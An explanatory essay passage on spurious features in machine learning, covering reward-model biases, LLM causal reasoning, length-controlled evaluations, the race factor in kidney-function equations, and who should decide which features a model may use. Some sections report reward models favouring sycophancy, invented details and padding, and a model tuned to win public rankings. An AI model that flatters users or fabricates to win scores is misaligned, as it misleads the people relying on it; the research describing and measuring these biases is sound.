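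Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, are more open about where the standard comes from. Their example is the word "Spielberg", which predicts a positive film review because many of the director's films are well liked. For each suspicious word, their program looks for a sentence that uses a different word in a similar context. It matches a positive sentence about Spielberg's direction with a positive one about the direction of someone named Kevin, which suggests that the name makes no difference. "Refreshing to see a movie that" matches "rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative review, so "refreshing" looks genuine.

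These comparisons are noisy because good matches are often missing, so the researchers had people label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine and trained a second classifier to predict those judgements from the quality and outcome of the matches. Its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. A classifier trained on words from one dataset usually worked about as well on another, so people may not have to label words for every new task.

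Removing the words this classifier flagged improved performance by up to 20% on film-review sentences where the spurious words were misleading, and by up to 30% on book reviews. Performance fell by about 20% where those words had been helpful. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of sentence will be when the model is in use, which the detector cannot measure.

### Language models that look for unwanted features

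A language model asked whether the sky determines a bird's species will answer correctly. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only what the pooled data can show. But outside knowledge can also mislead. Given a description of the coloured digits, a language model would probably choose shape, because labels in digit datasets normally depend on the digit. That choice would be wrong for the twin dataset.

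Much of the recent work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and it can pick up any feature that the chosen answers tend to share. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also found new biases involving the styles of particular models and the order of the answers.

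*BiasReducer* (2026) lists seven unwanted features beforehand: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A fixed list misses whatever its makers did not think of, so *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose candidates after reading sample answers and their scores. Other language models then rewrote answers to add or remove each candidate feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it.

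The search keeps the most promising candidates and generates variations on them. One run began with spelling mistakes because one sample answer happened to contain a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to spelling mistakes and repeated words but higher scores to extra spaces between words. The search ended with triple spaces, which the judge chose in only 3% of comparisons. A person probably wouldn't have thought to list triple spaces. The search also led the researchers to test invented details about events that never happened. The reward model scored answers with these details much higher, but the judge chose them only 16% of the time.

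After a manual check, 17 candidates remained, and a final test on new prompts confirmed 10. Triple spaces are clearly undesirable, but some of the 17 are less clear. One was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, and another was adding notes about assumptions and edge cases to computer code. Many people would want both. The search only identified features that the reward model scored highly. The judge model and the researchers who made the final check decided which ones were undesirable.

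Even finding out which behaviours a reward model scores highly is difficult. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. It tested each explanation by adding the named behaviour to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and by removing it from the winning answer, which should lower it. With the best combination of models, 48% of explanations passed both tests. For GPT-4o, an older model not trained for this task, the figure was 35% to 38%. An untested explanation is therefore quite likely to be wrong, even if it is fluent.

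He and colleagues then kept the explanations that seemed unrelated to the real quality of an answer and used them to retrain reward models. The decision about what is spurious happens in this filtering step. The two tests cannot check that decision, because a reward model may respond just as reliably to accuracy as to flattery.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a language model to write a grading guide that reproduces a reward model's choices. People can read the guide and decide which preferences to suppress. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the guide gave credit for concrete output such as code or lists, even with minor inaccuracies. For a reward model that compared web pages, the guide ranked appearance above function, and the reward model had chosen a good-looking page with broken buttons. The researchers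 do not yet know how reliably editing the guide would change the models trained with it.

### Listing what makes an answer good

A developer can also ask a language model for the features that should matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Crome, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash names five causes of a good answer, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. (Automatic rewriting of this kind is older than current language models. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, chose the words to change by statistical matching.)

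Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions. For example, it might put two explanations of photosynthesis under a question about train tickets. Neither answers the question, so the reward model learns to score them equally even if one is longer or better formatted, and nobody has to name length or formatting beforehand.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also trains on altered data. RewardBench is a standard test, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's text in ways that mostly should not change which answer is better.

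| Training method | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome improved a lot on altered text but not on data like its training data, as one would expect if it had stopped depending on superficial features. Lists and rewrites from a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, were also useful, giving a RewardBench score of 85.2%. However, the version of Crome that scores each answer separately did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions, scoring 65.8% against RRM's 69.2%.

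Crome's causal model assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on its causal attributes, and in practice the language model selects those attributes. If it left out warmth, the extra examples would not teach the reward model to value warmth in replies to grieving people. The theory also assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones, which is often false, since making an answer clearer can make it longer. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues recognize this, and they use the unrelated questions partly to address it.

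### Recalling causes and working them out

How far we can trust these lists depends on how well language models identify causes. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowledge of particular causes, such as that a hot stove burns, from reasoning about causes in general. They tested this general reasoning with variables called A, B and C. They told each model which variables were correlated and which were independent, then asked whether a causal claim followed. All 17 models did little better than chance.

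That result is now mainly of historical interest. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, repeated the test with newer models and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true claims it finds. Random guessing scored 0.20 and GPT-4 scored 0.29. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66, rising to 0.84 when the researchers split the reasoning into four prompts.

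Models have improved a lot since then. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives a model an invented story, a table of data and a question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and an unmeasured soil property affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. The model has to work out whether the data can answer the question, and decline if they can't. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a single right-or-wrong answer, including those where it should decline. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 81.4%.

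A strong model can therefore reason well from a causal structure that someone describes to it. Each story in CausalDS supplies that structure, but someone choosing features for a real task may have no description to give. The model then has to recall the structure or infer it from what the variables mean.

Language models can recall famous examples more easily. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the teaching example about smoking, tuberculosis and a visit to Asia. Given only the dataset's name and its variables, GPT-4 could reproduce every arrow in the causal diagram. A method based on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on this diagram, but only 0.54 on a diagram about Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training. Combining the language model's suggestions with statistical tests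 on data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

The drop may exaggerate the models' weakness, because the five experts behind the Alzheimer's diagram disagreed substantially. The diagram includes any arrow that at least two of them supported, so an individual expert would not have scored 1 either. The models are also old now.

Other researchers have found less evidence of memorization. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model did badly with incomplete descriptions of the variables but well with full ones, even when their order was scrambled, which suggests that it was using the meaning of the descriptions. *DMCD* (2026) also found no evidence that memorized diagrams explained its results. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), models were asked to recall the variables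 in six standard datasets and recalled many for only one. The paper acknowledges that this test cannot rule out earlier exposure to the other five.

Memorization is less of a problem when a language model names spurious features than when it is used for scientific discovery. A user who wants to know whether a metal marker causes pneumonia is happy with an answer the model has memorized. Memory is less useful for a new drug or an unfamiliar sensor, where nobody has yet written down what causes what.

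### Knowing the world and knowing the hospital

Even a language model trained on the entire medical literature may have no information about how staff at a particular hospital decide when to record pneumonia. The hospital could add its recent case numbers and a description of how its staff label scans to the prompt, and a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would probably draw the right conclusions. But someone still has to realize that the labelling procedure matters and write it down. A language model can help by generating questions about the procedure, which is probably a better use of its general knowledge than guessing.

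### From a plain request to a list of edits

Language models can also choose which internal features to edit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a tool called Auto Steer to do this. The user types a request such as "be concise and direct", and the tool generates some text that fits the request and some that does not. It then uses a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to find the features that distinguish the two, calculates how strongly to set each one, and returns a list of features and strengths to apply to the model.

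The user no longer has to search through thousands of components, but also no longer sees the choices that determine what the request means. If most of the women in the generated examples are nurses, a request for less attention to gender may also affect nursing. The user could discover this by reading the examples, but not from the request or the final list of numbers.

Arad and colleagues' results suggest that the labels on the components can be misleading too. Goodfire also offered a manual search, which shows the components most closely related to a request and lets the user pick. This is slower, but the user can at least see that "gender" brings up several components and has to decide which ones they meant.

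Before relying on a request to ignore a feature in medical or lending decisions, the user would need to see the examples and test the edited model on cases where the feature is present without its neighbours, or they are present without it.

### Asking the user

When several features fit the data, a system could ask the user which one to use instead of choosing for them. Suppose every waterbird in the training photographs is on water and every landbird is on land. A developer could train one model that classifies by the bird and another that classifies by the background, using a method like Teney and colleagues' for obtaining models that rely on different features. The system would then look for a picture on which the two models disagree, such as a landbird on water, and ask the user for the right label. A single answer would show whether the labels refer to birds or habitats, without the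 user needing to know the word "spurious".

More labels would not help with Colored MNIST, because shape and colour already conflict in about a third of the labelled training images, and the twin dataset has the same labelled images. It would be more useful to ask users how the labels were produced, or whether colour will still be correlated with the label where the model will be used. Many users could say whether someone chose the colour after seeing the label, even though few could say whether a relation is "confounded" or "selected".

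A system also has to select which questions to send to users. It could count how many predictions depend on the answer, so that a lender would get a question about postcodes if they changed 40 decisions in 1,000, but not about a font that changed one. This count can be misleading if it uses only data like the training data. If two features nearly always agree in that data, the choice between them will seem to make little difference, even if they are completely unrelated once the model is in use. The system should therefore also test invented or altered cases.

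When the user doesn't know the answer, which may happen, CausalDS rewards a model for declining, but someone who needs a prediction would also want to know which missing fact would settle the question. Sending every case where the features conflict to a person and letting the model handle the rest can fail. In the Colored MNIST test environment, the model would handle the 30% of images where shape and colour agree, and on those both are wrong three times out of four. A more useful signal is the rise in conflicts from 32.5% of images in training to 70% in the test environment. The system can detect this rise without any labels, and it is a good reason to ask again.

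## Whose judgement counts when people disagree

Asking the user which feature a model should rely on works well if nobody else has a stake in the answer. When other people do, more causal knowledge may not settle their disagreements. Two people can agree on why long answers win comparisons, or on how well race predicts a blood test result, and still disagree about whether a model should use the feature.

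### When a longer answer is a better one

Developers of language models often treat length as a spurious feature. Human raters and automated judges tend to choose the longer of two answers, so reward models learn to score long answers highly, and the language models trained on those scores write too much. This preference for length persists in current evaluations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies language models' ratings of medical answers and compares the ratings that the same judge gave to different answers to the same question. On one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In six-turn conversations from another dataset, the difference was 3 places.

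Judges who prefer longer answers may have good reasons. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information. The judge, also GPT-4, preferred the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details lost too, while answers with more relevant detail won. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly by adding information. Still, padding written on request is probably easier to spot than padding that a model has learned to write because it wins comparisons.

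Experts face the same ambiguity. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers compared 300 pairs again after the model had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the excellent document's original advantage over chance was associated with its length, though this estimate is very uncertain.

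The lawyers may have been swayed by length, or the longer version of the weaker document may have covered more relevant points. Yang and colleagues say that their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and that quality in law often consists of attention to detail and unusual cases. People could still disagree about which document is better even if an experiment did separate them, because a partner preparing for trial may want every unusual case in the document, while a client who pays for each hour of reading may not want them all.

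### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a language model compares answers from a model $m$ with those from a baseline $b$. They fit a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\tanh(\Delta) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

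The $\theta$ terms stand for each model's general strength, $\Delta$ is the standardized difference in length, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

Length control makes the test much harder to game. One version of GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The resulting ranking of models also correlated better with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models (0.98, up from 0.94). But Arena's voters may like long answers too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removes only bias.

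The method can also remove something valuable. Suppose two models give identical medical advice, except that one adds a necessary warning about drug interactions to half of its answers. Those answers are longer, and the judge prefers them 80% of the time. The other answers are the same length for both models, and each model wins 50% of the time, so the raw win rate is 65%. Because the advantage appears only where the lengths differ, the regression attributes almost all of it to length instead of the warning and gives a length-controlled win rate close to 50%.

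The question about equal length is ambiguous here because removing the warning from the longer answer would equalize the lengths, but so would adding a warning or 60 words of padding to the shorter one. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

Chatbot Arena has adopted a similar correction. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang add length and formatting to the regression that ranks the models. This moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They write that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", and note that explaining the reasoning behind an answer could make it both longer and better. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, lists the style-controlled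 version as the default view in late October 2026. Most visitors therefore see a ranking in which the site's operators have already decided how to treat length.

Another option is to require only partial neutrality. Fein and colleagues want a reward model to ignore length when the correctness of the answer is held fixed, so that a long wrong answer doesn't beat a short right one. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) uses training pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. Both approaches need someone to decide what counts as content, which is fairly easy for a maths problem but much harder for a letter of condolence.

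The right length also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) train a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, plus a component that sets how much length should matter for each question. The model agreed with human choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. Two earlier methods that suppressed length for every question scored 59.1% and 57.9%. On questions that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive, those two methods failed about 45% of the time and the ordinary model 19%. Part of that gap comes from how they sorted the questions, which was by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The overall accuracy is better evidence, but it treats the raters' choices as correct even though people disagree about those choices.

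Training a model to give shorter answers can change its other behaviour. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success.

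### Race in the estimate of kidney function

A disputed feature can affect someone's medical care. Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, because measuring it directly takes hours. They base the estimate on creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. After 2009, many US laboratories adopted an equation that calculated the rate from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

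The case for this factor combined a statistical, a causal and an ethical claim. The statistical claim was that Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The causal claim was that this was because Black people have more muscle. The evidence for this was thin, and race was at best a crude stand-in for muscle, which doctors could in principle measure. The ethical claim, which people seldom stated, was that it is acceptable to use a patient's race in decisions about their care if it improves the estimates on average. The statistical claim could be true even if the other two were false.

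In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. Because of the factor, if the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, so the Black patient could not start until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) had developed it and compared it with the old one in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The table shows the median error against measured kidney function, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

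| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without the race factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the factor without refitting the equation would have nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients. Refitting avoided this but made the estimates for everyone else less accurate. For Black patients the error stayed about the same size but changed direction, and the table doesn't show which direction is worse. An estimate that is too high can delay treatment and a place on the transplant list. One that is too low can lead doctors to prescribe too small a dose of some drugs, or stop a healthy person from donating a kidney.

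The task force judged that the new equation performed acceptably and did not disproportionately affect any one group. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. An equation that used both substances and no race factor was more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups, so better measurement settled part of the dispute. In January 2023 the US transplant network told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the old equations.

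The 2021 equation still uses sex, and few people object, although EU law bars insurers from pricing by sex. People who accept both the equation and the ban can't believe that models should never use protected attributes. They have to consider what the feature stands for, how the prediction will be used, and who gets hurt when the prediction is wrong.

### Who knows, who gains and who bears the errors

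Several groups could claim the right to make such a decision, and their knowledge and interests differ.

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain | Which errors they bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How they trained the model, but little about each place of use | Sales and high public rankings | Lost business, if someone traces the error to the model |
| Deployers, such as banks and hospitals | Their own cases, records and procedures | Lower costs and fewer losses | Errors that cost them money, such as unpaid loans, but rarely the cost of rejecting a good applicant |
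| Users | The purpose of the task and the circumstances | An answer that suits them | Nearly all errors if the answer concerns only themselves, and few if it concerns someone else |
| People affected | Facts about their lives that the records omit or get wrong | A favourable decision, whether or not it is accurate | The refused loan or the missed diagnosis |
| Regulators | Complaints and patterns across many organizations | Public trust | Blame for visible harm, but less often for benefits that a ban prevented |

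Developers usually decide by default. Bell and Wang observe that the correlations a model ought to learn depend on what its developer intended and expected. But developers may benefit from a feature that others consider spurious. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the Chatbot Arena rankings. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the model dropped in the rankings once they controlled for style, sentiment and emoji.

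The people affected bear the worst errors, so they have a strong claim to be heard, but they aren't neutral. Even an applicant who will not repay a loan wants the bank to approve it. They also disagree among themselves. A patient waiting for a kidney and a relative hoping to donate one could reasonably want the equation to err in opposite directions.

### Tests written by people with opposing interests

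Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, propose that no single group should define the standard for fairness. Developers, ethics teams, activists, journalists and affected individuals would each collect examples that reflect their own interests. Each collection is a "stress test" with a pass mark set in advance, and a system is fair only with respect to the tests it has passed. Anyone assessing a claim of fairness should therefore ask, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

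In effect, each group supplies its own target distribution, without having to name a spurious feature or draw a causal graph. Someone who thinks a hiring system undervalues women could submit, as a test, the applications of women who later did the job well. Test writers can keep their examples secret so that the developer can't train on them. A test may contain a single case, because some mistakes, such as labelling a person in a photograph as non-human, are unacceptable even once.

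Such tests could reveal a conflict between groups but not always resolve it, as the kidney equations show. Suppose one group requires that the median estimate for Black patients not be too high, and another requires that the median estimate for other patients be no more than 2 units too high. The 2009 equation fails the first test and passes the second, while the 2021 equation does the reverse. Lopez-Paz and colleagues do not combine results into one score, because they want the groups to discuss the conflict. Here the discussion might lead them to a better measurement, cystatin C. When no better measurement exists, somebody still has to choose which test the system may fail.

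The proposal also covers practical obstacles. Outsiders often can't query a bank's lending model at all, and a dishonest group could submit fabricated examples. Developers could quietly replace a model after a complaint, so the proposal includes digital signatures that tie each prediction to a particular version. Access is probably the most serious problem, because the people with the most reason to write a test often can't make anyone run it.

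### What the law asks of those who examine the data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this work compulsory. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including many that firms use for hiring or credit scoring. Providers, usually the developers, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires, so providers have something close to a legal duty to consider the target distribution.

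Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently requires some information about ethnicity. The EU AI Act therefore lets providers process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, so providers need to check which date applies to them.

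Some US rules place duties on deployers instead. A 2024 federal health rule required hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule covers tools like the kidney equation. New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, which compares how often the tools select people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The audit measures results, so an employer could comply without anyone examining the training data.

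These laws require people to look for bias but mostly let them decide which correlations are unacceptable. The AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but no role in examining the data.

### The case for user control

Many disagreements about features don't need a common answer. One person wants a two-line reply and another wants every detail, and a model that follows instructions can satisfy both. A developer who fixes the length for everyone will disappoint one of them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length of an answer is often undefined until someone specifies it. One model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the length it was told to aim for.

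A wrong central decision can also affect everyone at once. The race factor reached patients across the United States through routine laboratory reports, and many of them probably never knew about it. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped it in 2017, four years before the national recommendation. If only the equation's developers or a national regulator could have made that choice, the hospital could not have acted on its doubts, and others could not have learned from its experience.

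The case for letting users decide is also moral, because people are entitled to run their own lives, including by making choices that experts consider unwise. A patient may want a model to use her ancestry to estimate her risk of an inherited disease, and a developer who blocks this to protect her from bias is overruling her about her own body. Users also know what instructions they gave and can change them, whereas a preference built into a reward model may remain hidden even from its developers.

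### The case for fixed limits

Letting users decide which features are spurious assumes that they are choosing for themselves. A loan officer who tells a model to consider an applicant's ethnicity is exercising control over someone else, and a protection that the officer can switch off does not protect the applicant. The applicant can't see the instruction, may never learn why the bank refused the loan, and suffers most of the harm if the prediction is wrong.

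An insurer that stops using sex to set its prices may be unable to sustain the change if its rivals continue. They can offer lower prices to whichever sex makes fewer claims, leaving the insurer with customers who cost more to insure. It must then raise its prices or return to the old practice. A rule that binds every insurer removes this pressure, but an instruction from a single user cannot.

A limit can also protect people from an accurate prediction. Someone in a group with a high default rate may still object to being judged by what other members have done. The loan officer's knowledge of local conditions doesn't answer this objection. A society that wants to guarantee equal treatment has to enforce it even when unequal treatment would be profitable.

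Limits also have to cover substitutes, such as postcodes for ethnicity, so whoever enforces them has to check the model's decisions as well as its instructions. A limit can hurt the people it is meant to help. Simply deleting the race factor from the kidney equations, for example, would have made their estimates less accurate for Black patients.

The case for limiting users' control is stronger when a model's errors harm other people rather than the users themselves. Users should decide how long answers are in a private conversation, but lenders should not decide whether a model uses ethnicity. Medical care is harder because a doctor gives the instruction and a patient bears most of the consequences. The patient should at least be able to find out that race affected an estimate and ask for a better test. Those who set the limits also need a way to revise them, since the 2009 equation kept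 its race factor for 12 years before the national recommendation changed.
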